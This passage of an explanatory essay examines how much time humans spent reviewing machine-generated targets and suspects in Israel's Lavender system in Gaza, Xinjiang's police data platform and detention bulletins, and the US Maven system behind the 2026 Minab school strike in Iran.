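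In a longer statement that June, the IDF (2024) described the procedure its staff must follow. A trained analyst identifies the target. When a tool such as the Gospel suggests a building, the analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the identification. After a separate assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians, an operational commander, advised by people from several professions, decides whether to strike. A person's presence in Lavender can't be the only basis for treating him as a target. The military also says the tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error.

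As written, this review is far stronger than the one B. described, with two people checking the target's identity before a commander considers the strike. But the statement only sets out rules, and doesn't report how long analysts spent on each person, how many names they handled or how often they rejected one.

### Whether both accounts can be true

In *Expedient or Reckless?*, war crimes researcher Elliott (2024) suggests that the two sides are mostly describing different things. The military describes what the tools are for and how targeting is supposed to work, while the officers describe what people did with the tools in the first weeks of the war. Elliott notes that the military hasn't explicitly denied the 20-second review. This explanation is plausible and doesn't require either side to have invented its story.

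In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. Abraham obtained footage of the lecture, in which the officer said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and that humans made the final decisions. He may have meant a program other than Lavender. Even so, the lecture appears to conflict with the military's statement that it doesn't use AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist, unless the military had stopped using the system by the time it made that statement.

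The accounts also differ on who the approver was. B. spoke of authorising bombings, whereas the military says that only operational commanders do that. If B. was the analyst at the start of the process, a strike took much longer than 20 seconds to approve. But the extra time would have done little to protect a man misidentified because of his second-hand phone if later officers relied on B.'s identification.

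Elliott also doubts that lawyers could have kept up. The military said it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Tal Mimran, an Israeli academic who defends the army's procedures, had estimated that at most 50 lawyers served the relevant command in rotation. Elliott assumes that ten were working on targets at any one time and finds it implausible that they could diligently review every target.

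His figures are less damning than he suggests, because they work out to almost 17 minutes per target for each lawyer, more than five times the median review in Utah. That may still be too little time to judge the danger to everyone living in a building. But even a longer review won't reveal a misidentified target if the lawyer takes the target's identity as given.

Brian Cox, a former military lawyer who reviewed targets late in the American war in Afghanistan, objected in the comments below the article. He wrote that commanders learn to apply the law themselves and that a lawyer can't always see every file, especially in a war of this size. Elliott answered that Israel itself cites legal review as evidence that its strikes are lawful. Cox's own experience supports more review where time allows. He had taken part in thousands of reviews and said that on several occasions a concern he raised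 had prevented civilian deaths.

Cox also objected that the sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't test their knowledge or motives. That's a fair point, though these officers were describing their own conduct. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that Abraham divides his sources into two groups, one of which sees nothing wrong with what it did. Officers who thought a short check was sensible had less reason to exaggerate how short it was.

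The 20-second figure is B.'s description of his own work, but *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up article in +972 Magazine, attributed it to "intelligence officers" in general. The report that the check only confirmed the target was male is better supported, since Abraham attributes it to several sources.

The officers also disagree about dates. The approval to rely on Lavender reportedly came about two weeks into the war, but one officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Another said the army began tracking everyone on the list a few weeks into the war, when ground troops entered Gaza. If E. is right, the army may have used the 20-second check only briefly and on far fewer than 37,000 people.

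In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, the analyst Noah Sylvia writes that outsiders can't fully test such claims unless the military gives them access to its systems. He thinks automation bias, pressure to produce targets and tiredness probably combined to make the checks so short. He also argues that the number of strikes makes it harder to believe that people thoroughly analysed each target. The number is some evidence of this, but the staffing figures show that an army of this size could have reviewed even 37,000 names properly if it had wanted to.

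### Later reports and denials

In November 2023, months before Abraham's report on Lavender, the Israeli military acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to a magazine interview with Abraham archived by the AI Incident Database. A Washington Post investigation, described by The Jerusalem Post in December 2024, found that senior officers had argued over whether the recommendations got enough scrutiny. In its response, carried by the NZ Herald, the military said the tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians.

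The dispute returned in September 2026, when a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor opened in Venice. Its title, *NAZA*, is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The film, produced by the Guardian, uses testimony from 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). That is four times as many as in the Lavender article. The film isn't fully independent confirmation, because it draws on earlier investigative reporting and shares a journalist with it.

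Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* reported that Israeli officials condemned the film when almost nobody had seen it. The military firmly denied the film's claim that commanders had approved strikes expected to kill hundreds of bystanders.

Ben Daniel writes that in January 2026 Israeli military officials accepted a death toll in Gaza of around 70,000, after routinely disputing the Gaza health ministry's figures during the fighting. The military hasn't made a similar concession about the reviews. When it updated its statement on Lavender and the Gospel on 19 October 2026, a few weeks after the premiere, it still said that an analyst must assess the intelligence behind every target, but it didn't say how long that takes.

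## Xinjiang's police data platform and its weekly lists

Written orders required officials in Xinjiang, in north-west China, to check people one by one and send anyone they couldn't clear to a camp. In one week of June 2017, a police computer system there gave local governments the names of 24,412 "suspicious" people. By the end of that week, officials had put more than 16,000 of them in camps or criminal detention.

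The authorities used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police data platform, in a crackdown on Xinjiang's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. They described the crackdown as a fight against terrorism. According to Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), credible estimates put the number of people in "political education" camps at up to a million.

### How the platform chose people

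A state-owned military contractor, China Electronics Technology Group, built the platform. Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officials use with it and hired a Berlin security company to reverse engineer the app. The platform draws on street cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters and parcel deliveries, and on devices that detect nearby phones. Officials add details that these sources can't provide, such as a person's blood type, bank account and relatives. The app lists 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp, and 36 types of people for special attention. These types include people who seldom use their front door and people who collect money for mosques "with enthusiasm".

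Much of the flagging seems to follow simple rules. For example, if the person buying petrol isn't the car's registered owner, the platform prompts an official to find out why. Human Rights Watch couldn't inspect the central system, so it doesn't know whether more sophisticated methods also pick out names.

The official receives an "investigative mission", a short alert with the person's details and the reason for suspicion. The official then questions the person or a relative and fills in a form. For unusual electricity use, the form offers a menu of explanations, including new appliances, renovation, farming and "no explanation". Finally, the official decides whether the police should investigate further.

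In principle, this review is better than a judge's in Utah or an intelligence officer's in Gaza, because the reviewer can meet the person and hear an innocent explanation. But although China's constitution requires a prosecutor or court to approve every arrest, Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) found no sign that either took part, and concluded that police and other officials made the decision alone.

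### The week of 19 June 2017

The figures for that week come from the China Cables, secret documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and its media partners published in 2019. The documents include a manual for running the camps and four bulletins about the platform. An expert on classified Chinese documents told ICIJ that the China Cables looked "very authentic".

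The regional Communist Party's command for the crackdown wrote the bulletins. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June and reports what officials had done about the 24,412 people on the platform's list.

| Outcome by 25 June | People | Share of the list |
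|---|---|---|
| Camp ("education and training") | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Criminal detention | 706 | 2.9% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 1.7% |

The bulletin has no category for people whom officials checked and cleared. Even if all 419 people with no listed outcome had been cleared, they would make up less than 2% of everyone on the list. Some of the prefecture figures in the English translation don't add up, but those for Kashgar, which had the most names, do. Officials there sent 11,165 people to camps, put 1,033 under surveillance and couldn't yet detain 4,156. These figures account for all 16,354 people listed in Kashgar, so none of them can have been cleared.

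Officials may have decided that some of the people under surveillance were harmless, but they hadn't necessarily decided this about any of the 5,508. The bulletin lists the obstacles officials reported, most of which involved finding or identifying people. Some had moved away, some had died while other people kept using their documents, and some had phones registered in another name. Officials also found public employees and university students "difficult to handle".

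In the bulletin, the command still complained of "mediocre handling" and called people who were hard to check "risks within risks". Zhu Hailun added a handwritten note telling local Party and police chiefs to step up the examinations and report back. Zenz (2022) describes Zhu in *The Xinjiang Police Files* as the region's second most powerful official at the time.

In March 2019 the Chinese government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014, which is fewer than the number of people officials in four prefectures there sent to camps in one week.

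### What officials had to do with each name

Bulletin No. 14 tells officials to choose a measure based on the weight of a person's "tags", the labels that mark someone as a risk. Several tags on one person, or on members of the same group, call for harsher treatment. An official who followed this instruction closely would have had little to decide after finding the person. Public employees who had broken no rule could clear matters up with their employer and sign a guarantee, but the bulletin describes no such option for a farmer or a shopkeeper.

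The other three bulletins order checks "one by one" and specify what officials should do next. Bulletin No. 2, from 16 June, covers 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas, and 4,341 who had obtained documents from Chinese embassies and consulates. If officials couldn't rule out terrorism, they were to deport those who had given up Chinese citizenship, and send those in the country who were still citizens to a camp first and examine them there.

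On 21 June, Bulletin No. 9 listed 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account at least three times with the same identity card. It gave local officials three days to report back on detentions.

Bulletin No. 20, from 29 June, concerns Zapya, an app that sends files directly from one phone to another. ICIJ's *How China targets Uighurs one by one for using a mobile app* explains that the app is popular where internet service is poor, and that its developer encouraged users to share the Quran and other religious teachings. The platform counted almost 1.9 million Uyghur users and picked out 40,557 who also had harmful tags. Officials had three days to investigate them and report. If it was "not possible at the moment to eliminate suspicion", they were to send the person to "concentrated training" for further screening.

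The words "at the moment" cover both a person against whom an official has found evidence and a person whom the official hasn't had time to investigate properly. A judge in Utah who still doubts the grounds for a search is supposed to refuse the warrant, but in Xinjiang the doubt itself was a reason to detain. A leaked spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture, which Human Rights Watch calls the Aksu List, gives the reasons for more than 2,000 detentions, usually in a sentence or two. An official recorded that one man was sent to a camp because suspicion of him "cannot be eliminated".

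### How a deadline fills a camp

Suppose an official receives 40 names and has three eight-hour days to check them. That allows 36 minutes for each person, including travel. If a proper visit takes an hour, the official can finish only 24. Say 20 of those 24 people have a good explanation and four don't. The 16 people the official didn't visit are still under suspicion when the report is due, so they are sent to a camp along with the four, making 20 in total.

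If the platform sends 80 names instead, the official still completes 24 visits and clears 20 people, but 60 now go to a camp. The official knows only that the extra 40 were on the list. Under the opposite default, those 40 would have stayed home because their checks were unfinished.

According to the bulletins, detainees would get a further review inside the camp, but in the summer of 2017 that review probably offered little chance of release. On 28 May, less than three weeks before Bulletin No. 2, Xinjiang's Party secretary, Chen Quanguo, told officials that detainees could not be released. Zenz quotes a transcript of the speech from the Xinjiang Police Files, a large collection of documents that an anonymous hacker took from police computers. Officials did later consider individual releases, and a list from Karakax county, dated around June 2019, records their judgments on whether each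 detainee should stay.

The 36 minutes in the example is invented, because the bulletins don't record how long officials spent on each person or how many officials did the checking. They also don't separate people whom officials investigated and still suspected from people whom nobody had time to investigate. So we can't tell how many people went to camps only because officials ran out of time.

Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents, and Chen boasted in his May speech that 100,000 police were hunting suspects. Spending two hours on each of the 40,557 Zapya users would have taken about 3,400 officials three eight-hour days. That seems possible with so many staff, even with the other work the platform generated.

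But two hours is rarely enough to prove that someone isn't a terrorist. An official could look through a user's phone and talk to the neighbours, but couldn't establish that the user had never sent a forbidden video. Investigating each user for 40 hours would have taken almost 68,000 officials over the same three days. When officials have to eliminate suspicion, an investigation can take almost any amount of time, so adding staff helps less than it would if the police had to prove their suspicion.

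An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that he and his colleagues couldn't finish their checks "if we were to go through them all seriously". In the early days, the police and village committee took away anyone the officials marked as suspicious. Later, the officials asked leading questions. If the system had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in his fields, and if he said yes they recorded that everything was fine. Both practices were rubber-stamping, but the later one kept people out of the camps. The official wasn't sure whether conscience or tiredness had changed their behaviour.

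More review time wouldn't have saved everyone on the Aksu List, because many of the reasons it gave were probably accurate. The platform flagged one woman, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, for "links to sensitive countries" after she received four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch rang the number and reached her sister. The Xinjiang police already knew about the sister and had questioned Ms. T about her because she lived abroad. In most police investigations, learning that the caller was a sister would have settled the matter, but the Xinjiang police regarded this ordinary family tie as suspicious. A longer review would only have confirmed the tie.

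### Quotas and penalties for leniency

The same official gave the clearest evidence of quotas. He said officials at first arrested people for spreading terrorist videos, funding a banned group or taking part in riots. Then every locality received an arrest quota, and "we began to arrest people randomly". They arrested drunkards, people who argued with neighbours and people they considered lazy, and accused them of extremism.

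His account is a single anonymous one, and none of the four bulletins sets a number of people to detain. The app scores officials on completing their tasks, and their supervisors can monitor the scores, but a score for finishing checks isn't a quota for arrests. According to Zenz, police spreadsheets show that 12.3 to 12.7 per cent of adults from ethnic minorities in Konasheher county were in some form of detention in 2018. Quotas could explain that figure, but so could very broad grounds for suspicion.

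Chen's May 2017 speech is further evidence that officials had reason to fear being lenient. In it, he attacked the police in Kizilsu, one of the four prefectures in Bulletin No. 14, for being too soft when they detained people. He also urged officials to "round up everyone who should be rounded up", according to *The Xinjiang Papers*, a 2019 New York Times report on another leak. Unlike the Israeli army's demands for more targets, this slogan set no daily total that officials could reach.

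Chen purged officials he suspected of obstructing him. Wang Yongzhi, who ran the Party in Yarkand county, went to jail after releasing more than 7,000 of the county's 20,000 detainees, according to Quartz's *China sees online tributes to official who freed Uyghurs in Xinjiang*. Human Rights Watch says that failing to meet the campaign's demands was especially dangerous for officials from ethnic minorities, because officials considered disloyal were also detained in the campaign.

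An official deciding whether to clear a villager therefore had to think about his own safety. He could be blamed if he cleared someone who later caused trouble, because his name was on the form, but if he sent a harmless person to a camp, he had followed the bulletin. Even an official with a whole day for each check would have had this reason to leave some people under suspicion.

### China's response and the platform today

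The Chinese government describes the camps as vocational training centres and says its technology targets criminals "with precision". A December 2019 Associated Press story in the Macau Daily Times reported that Xinjiang officials and the foreign ministry had not directly denied that the leaked documents were authentic. But China's embassy in London had dismissed the China Cables as fabricated. When the UN human rights office published a critical assessment of Xinjiang in 2022, China replied that it "distorts China's laws and policies" (WorldECR, 2022). In none of these statements did China explain how officials could have properly checked 24,412 people in a week.

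By 2020 the authorities were using the platform for more than detention. Human Rights Watch found that officials used the platform's data to vet applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes, and to choose politically reliable Uyghurs for factory work elsewhere in China. The same contractor had also won a nearly $43 million contract to build a similar system in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, another Chinese region with a large Muslim population.

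China says it has closed the camps. The UN office found in 2022 that even if this was true, the laws and policies behind them "remain in place", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN report finds it reasonable to conclude forced labour present in Xinjiang*. In August 2024 the office said that many of the problematic laws and policies still applied. That statement did not address the platform, and the leaked lists end in 2019, so neither shows whether officials in Xinjiang still receive names with three days to clear them.

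## The US Maven system and the Minab school strike

The US military has tried to ease the shortage of review time with software, the Maven Smart System, that gathers evidence for its officers. The system came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI into military work. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it. By May 2025, more than 20,000 people reportedly used the system. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the current number at roughly 80,000, assuming that growth continued at the pace Palantir claims.

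### From nine programs to one screen

An officer preparing a strike used to need eight or nine separate programs. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said people were "literally moving detections left and right" between them. Analysts sometimes had to consult printouts from terminals in different places. Drones also filmed more than the available analysts could watch.

Maven puts the material on one map, from drone video and radar to intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. A strike then goes through these steps:

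1. Computer-vision models search video and satellite images and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
2. A person checks the label that the model has given it.
3. The user selects the target, and another algorithm ranks the aircraft or other forces that could hit it, using limits such as time, distance and fuel.
4. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

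Since late 2024 Maven has included Anthropic's Claude, a large language model. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Claude scans and summarises documents. Commanders can also ask for a list of one kind of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that after an attack the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026, when the company refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has since made agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI and Google.

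An officer who relies on one of these summaries, like the duty officer in the warehouse example, can't consider anything the summary omits. Maven is supposed to show where civilians are, but the demonstrations CSIS describes are mostly about finding targets and choosing weapons. They don't show how an officer would come across evidence against striking a target.

### Targets per hour

In 2024 a targeting officer told Bloomberg that he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. An average reader reads about 180 words in 45 seconds. The figures are one officer's estimate of what he could do, and he may seldom have worked at that pace for a full hour.

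The army's 18th Airborne Corps tested the system during exercises in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that a cell of about 20 people could match the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps also aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

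The largest figures for Maven measure how many targets it can process. It could process about 1,000 a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media (2026), which drew on the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Much of this work is finding a target and fixing its position, which happens before anyone authorises a strike.

| What the figure counts | Rate | Average time for each |
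|---|---|---|
| One officer's approvals without Maven | 30 an hour | 2 minutes |
| One officer's approvals with Maven | 80 an hour | 45 seconds |
| Decisions, as an aim for the corps | 1,000 an hour | 72 seconds, if 20 people share them |
| Targets processed before language models | 1,000 a day | 86 seconds, day and night |
| Targets processed with language models | 5,000 a day | 17 seconds, day and night |
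| Targets struck on the first day in Iran | Over 1,000 | Under 86 seconds, day and night |

The last three times come from dividing up a day, so they don't measure how long anyone looked at a target. The United States also struck far fewer than 5,000 targets a day. The Washington Post (2026) reported a total of 5,500 by 11 March, the twelfth day of the war with Iran, or about 460 a day. Maven could process almost that twelve-day total in one day.

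If all 5,000 daily targets went to an approver, three minutes for each would take 250 hours a day, the work of 42 officers reviewing for six hours each. Ten minutes for each would require 139 officers working the same hours. The American military could find that many people, but perhaps not enough with the right training.

### Where the saved time went

The best argument for Maven is that it mostly saves time that analysts weren't spending on judgement. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. In an hour-long task, that leaves less than two minutes for analysis. If software cut the gathering to five minutes, an analyst could spend five times as long on analysis and still finish in about a quarter of an hour.

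Showing the radar, video and intercepts on one map may also help an analyst notice when they conflict, which is hard to do when they are spread across nine programs. Commanders still make the final decision. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

That conclusion may be right, but CSIS supports it with evidence about output, namely how many targets people handled and how few people they needed. It gives no figures on how often they accepted or rejected bad targets. An approver who had stopped checking would also score very well on the output measures.

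The figures from the exercise also suggest that the corps used the time Maven saved to cut staff rather than to analyse each target for longer. If 97 per cent of the work in 2003 was gathering data, software that did all of it would have cut a staff of 2,000 to 60. The corps managed with 20, so each target got about a third of the human analysis it would have had before. The calculation is crude because Cukor was speaking loosely, the 2003 cell had other work, and software now does some of the analysis too. But nobody seems to have reported an exercise in which officers with Maven took longer over each target than officers without it.

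Manson, who wrote a book about Project Maven, says the process now moves so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check is quietly weakening. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told Albergotti that officers risked becoming "overly reliant on machine outputs".

### The first day of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, the American military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. According to CSIS, that was ten times as many as was possible before Maven existed.

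The first day's rate doesn't prove that anyone hurried. Many of the targets had been on American lists for years, though critics of the campaign often cite the number as if officers had chosen them all that day. Reviewing 1,000 targets for three minutes each takes 50 hours of work, which nine officers could finish in a day, and planners had more than a day.

A better criticism is that striking faster requires more target records to be correct at once. A military that can hit 100 targets on the first day can pick the 100 it knows most about, but one that can hit 1,000 will also rely on records that nobody has looked at for a long time, unless it checks ten times as many or holds back some strikes.

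The Pentagon had meanwhile been cutting the staff who help with such checks. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), an NPR story carried by WYSU, reported a 90 per cent cut to the teams that work on preventing civilian deaths. CENTCOM's team went from ten specialists to one full-time employee, according to *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*, a summary of CNN reporting by the Turkish outlet Harici. Going from ten specialists for 100 targets to one for 1,000 would raise the load from ten targets per specialist to 1,000. This comparison exaggerates the change, because the specialists didn't vet every target by themselves, but the number of specialists fell while the number of targets rose.

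### The school in Minab

Strikes on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Just Security notes that the school stood on a block that also contained buildings used by the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The naval buildings were a lawful target, but the school was not.

Satellite pictures show that the school and the base were in one compound in 2013, but that by 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. A picture from December 2025 shows dozens of children playing in the yard.

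The American target list did not reflect the change. The Washington Post reported that the school building was listed as a factory, while other accounts say the records treated it as part of the naval base. According to CNN's first report on the cause, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, CENTCOM's planners had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service.

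President Donald Trump at first suggested that Iran might have been responsible and said that Iran also had Tomahawks, the American cruise missiles that experts identified in footage of the attack. Several munitions experts told CNN that Iran has none.

Sources disagree on the death toll. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Cohen's July article for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. That total of 182 is close to the figure of about 180 in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). NPR said in March that the strike had killed at least 165 civilians, and the Arms Control Association says more than 170. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, gives a much lower estimate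 of 120 children.

Some of these figures count only children and others count everyone, but that doesn't explain the gap between 120 and 168 children. When the Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack four months later, it found no complete list of the dead and couldn't establish how many missiles had hit the site. Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths in war, has been collecting names from public testimony. Its list of staff includes the principals of a girls' school and a boys' school.

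### A note in a separate program

Reporters have found two separate failures behind the strike. The first was that the people approving the target had no way to see the existing evidence against it.

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the military's official target-development database, so the information never reached commanders. The Decoder's headline describes the note as "saying one was a school", but the article reports only that the analyst flagged changes, so we don't know how explicit the note was.

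The official database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditors criticised the system in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws, DIA, which runs both MIDB and MARS, did not directly address them and said its analysts' work was thorough.

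Maven was supposed to end this kind of separation. CENTCOM already had 179 sources feeding into it in 2024, but that doesn't help if the source with the crucial note isn't among them, or if the note doesn't change the official record. No published account establishes whether a Maven user could have found the note by searching, and even if it was there, an officer would have needed a reason to look.

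According to The Decoder, people reviewed the building several times after 2019, but nobody updated the database. In a letter to the defence secretary, the Democratic senator Tim Kaine complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine, 2026). Revalidation is supposed to be a fresh check. But if the reviewers worked from the existing record, they were only checking the record against itself, and each new date on the file would have made the target look better supported.

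The age of the pictures they used is unclear. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. Harici, following CNN, says the record contained information more than ten years old. If the Times was right, the pictures showed the fence and the separate entrance, since both were there by 2016. Someone would still have had to notice them, which is hard without an older picture for comparison.

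Like the bakery note in the warehouse example, this note would have fitted in one line of the summary. "2019: analyst reports changes, may no longer be military" applies to one building and gives the approver something specific to check.

### The warnings commanders bypassed

In the second failure, commanders did receive a warning but approved the targets anyway. CNN reported on 7 July 2026, citing three people familiar with the decisions, that senior officers had received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as quoted by Common Dreams. Two of the three sources said the officers approved the targets for "expediency", to avoid delaying the target lists at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

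The warnings appeared in the database that staff used to develop targets. Only a senior officer could approve adding a target to a strike list, and that approval took place in the same database. Both MIDB and MARS indicated that the information had to be updated before use, but the software evidently allowed an officer to go ahead without an update.

Analysts had thousands of targets to update, and Pentagon leaders kept pressing junior officers for more, according to Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the CNN report. The analysts began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that posed the most direct threat to American forces. They left fixed sites until later and had not reached the one in Minab when the war began.

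That was a sensible order for updating records, because a launcher can move within the hour while a naval base stays where it is. But for the same reason, strikes on fixed sites could usually have waited until their records were updated. Commanders instead attacked this one on the first day, using the old record. They might answer that the first day offers surprise, and that boats and weapons at a naval base may be gone by the second. This is a reason to check the base early, and at most to strike the parts that were certainly military.

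Updating the site records may not have taken much work. If 3,000 fixed sites needed an update and an analyst took 15 minutes to compare an old picture of each with a new one, the job would take 750 hours, or about ten days for 13 analysts working six hours a day. These numbers are invented, and a picture doesn't always show what a building is for, but in Minab a new one would have shown a fence, a second entrance and children in the yard.

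A shortage of trained staff may have been a bigger problem than a shortage of time. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely fill the jobs. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. American doctrine includes an optional step, called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Nobody has publicly established whether CENTCOM vetted the Minab target.

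The sources describe officers bypassing warnings for expediency, which means they understood the warnings and accepted the risk, rather than being too overloaded to read them. The published summaries of these sources don't explain whether commanders considered the warnings one target at a time or approved a whole list at once. If they considered each target, somebody read that the record for this site was out of date and still approved it, but if they approved the whole list, perhaps nobody looked at the site at all.

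The wording of the warning can't have helped. It marked a record only as old, which could apply equally to a school or a disused bunker, so officers couldn't tell from it which old records were dangerous. The number of targets that carried the warning isn't public. If most did, obeying every warning would have meant delaying much of the first day's bombing, and officers would have had good reason to treat it as routine. If only a few did, the officers are much harder to excuse. Commanders could have learned from the 2019 note which old records to worry about, but the note was in another program.

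These accounts depend on anonymous sources. CENTCOM declined to comment to CNN because the investigation was still open. A White House official replied that the United States "does not target civilians". That statement is consistent with the report, in which nobody claimed that commanders knew they were attacking a school.

### Whether to blame people or AI

Officials and former officers, speaking to reporters, disputed many critics' early suspicion that AI had picked the school. In March The New York Times (2026) reported that officials considered new technology an unlikely cause and that Claude does not directly create targets. Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists before a war. According to these sources, Minab was a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose in advance, and people rather than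 software had put it on the list.

Reports conflict about Claude's part in the campaign. The Decoder, citing earlier coverage, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both this and what officials told The New York Times could be true if Claude selected and ranked places already on CENTCOM's lists. In that case, the software might have changed the school's rank but wouldn't have been the reason it was listed.

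Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake. An internet search could have found the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings, and software can compare thousands of pairs of satellite pictures without getting tired. This is plausible if someone has set up the system to run those checks, but a system that read only the official database would have repeated the same error more quickly.

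The military apparently had software that could compare old and new images of a site pixel by pixel. Human reviewers look over targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice something odd, they commonly send the site to this software. Albergotti's sources didn't know whether anyone had requested a comparison for Minab. A reviewer with an old picture and an old label had little reason to request one, because only the comparison would have shown anything odd. It would make more sense to run the comparison on every fixed target and give reviewers the ones that had changed. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times they wanted something similar, an automatic check against public services such as Google Maps.

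The officials are probably right that people made the error, but the speed of the new system may still have mattered. Albergotti himself writes that the more immediate worry is whether reviewers can keep up, or will approve strikes without enough time to vet them. Maven let the military strike so many targets on the first day that an old record was more likely to be used. There is no evidence yet that Maven caused commanders to bypass the warnings, and leaders demanding more targets could have had the same effect on officers working from paper lists.

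### The investigation

By 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026), published the next day, that the use of old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions required by the laws of war. Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon elevates investigation into Iran school strike* (2026) reported that the Pentagon then moved to a formal administrative inquiry, known as a "15-6" after an army regulation. A general from outside CENTCOM led it.

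He or she submitted a report to CENTCOM in April. On 19 May CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end". Lawmakers were still asking for the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). An American official told Cohen that the delay was due to the need to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

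Cohen also found that the military had left out a standard step. After a notable strike, analysts usually assess the damage in three stages, and in the third they review all the relevant images and intelligence. In this case they finished the first two within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented and said the Pentagon was in "damage control". The official replied that the formal inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time.

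Utah's judges rarely learn which of their warrants were bad, but the military knew within days that approving this strike had been a terrible mistake. Even so, CENTCOM allowed only a handful of officers to see what the investigators had learned from their interviews. According to Cohen's sources, the material could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes.

One official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) quotes a CNN source who said officers knew within days how the mistake had happened, because "it was obviously old info". In July, Trump accepted that old intelligence might have been the cause but told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

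The Pentagon had still not released the report on 24 July, when Kaine asked the defence secretary when it would come out. He also asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target and what happens to the target afterwards, and he wanted answers by 14 August. In September Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab school* (2026) reported that officials involved in the inquiry said the military had known within hours that it was responsible. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story, though its timing agrees with the Associated Press account.

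## The USS Vincennes and the Navy's evidence displays

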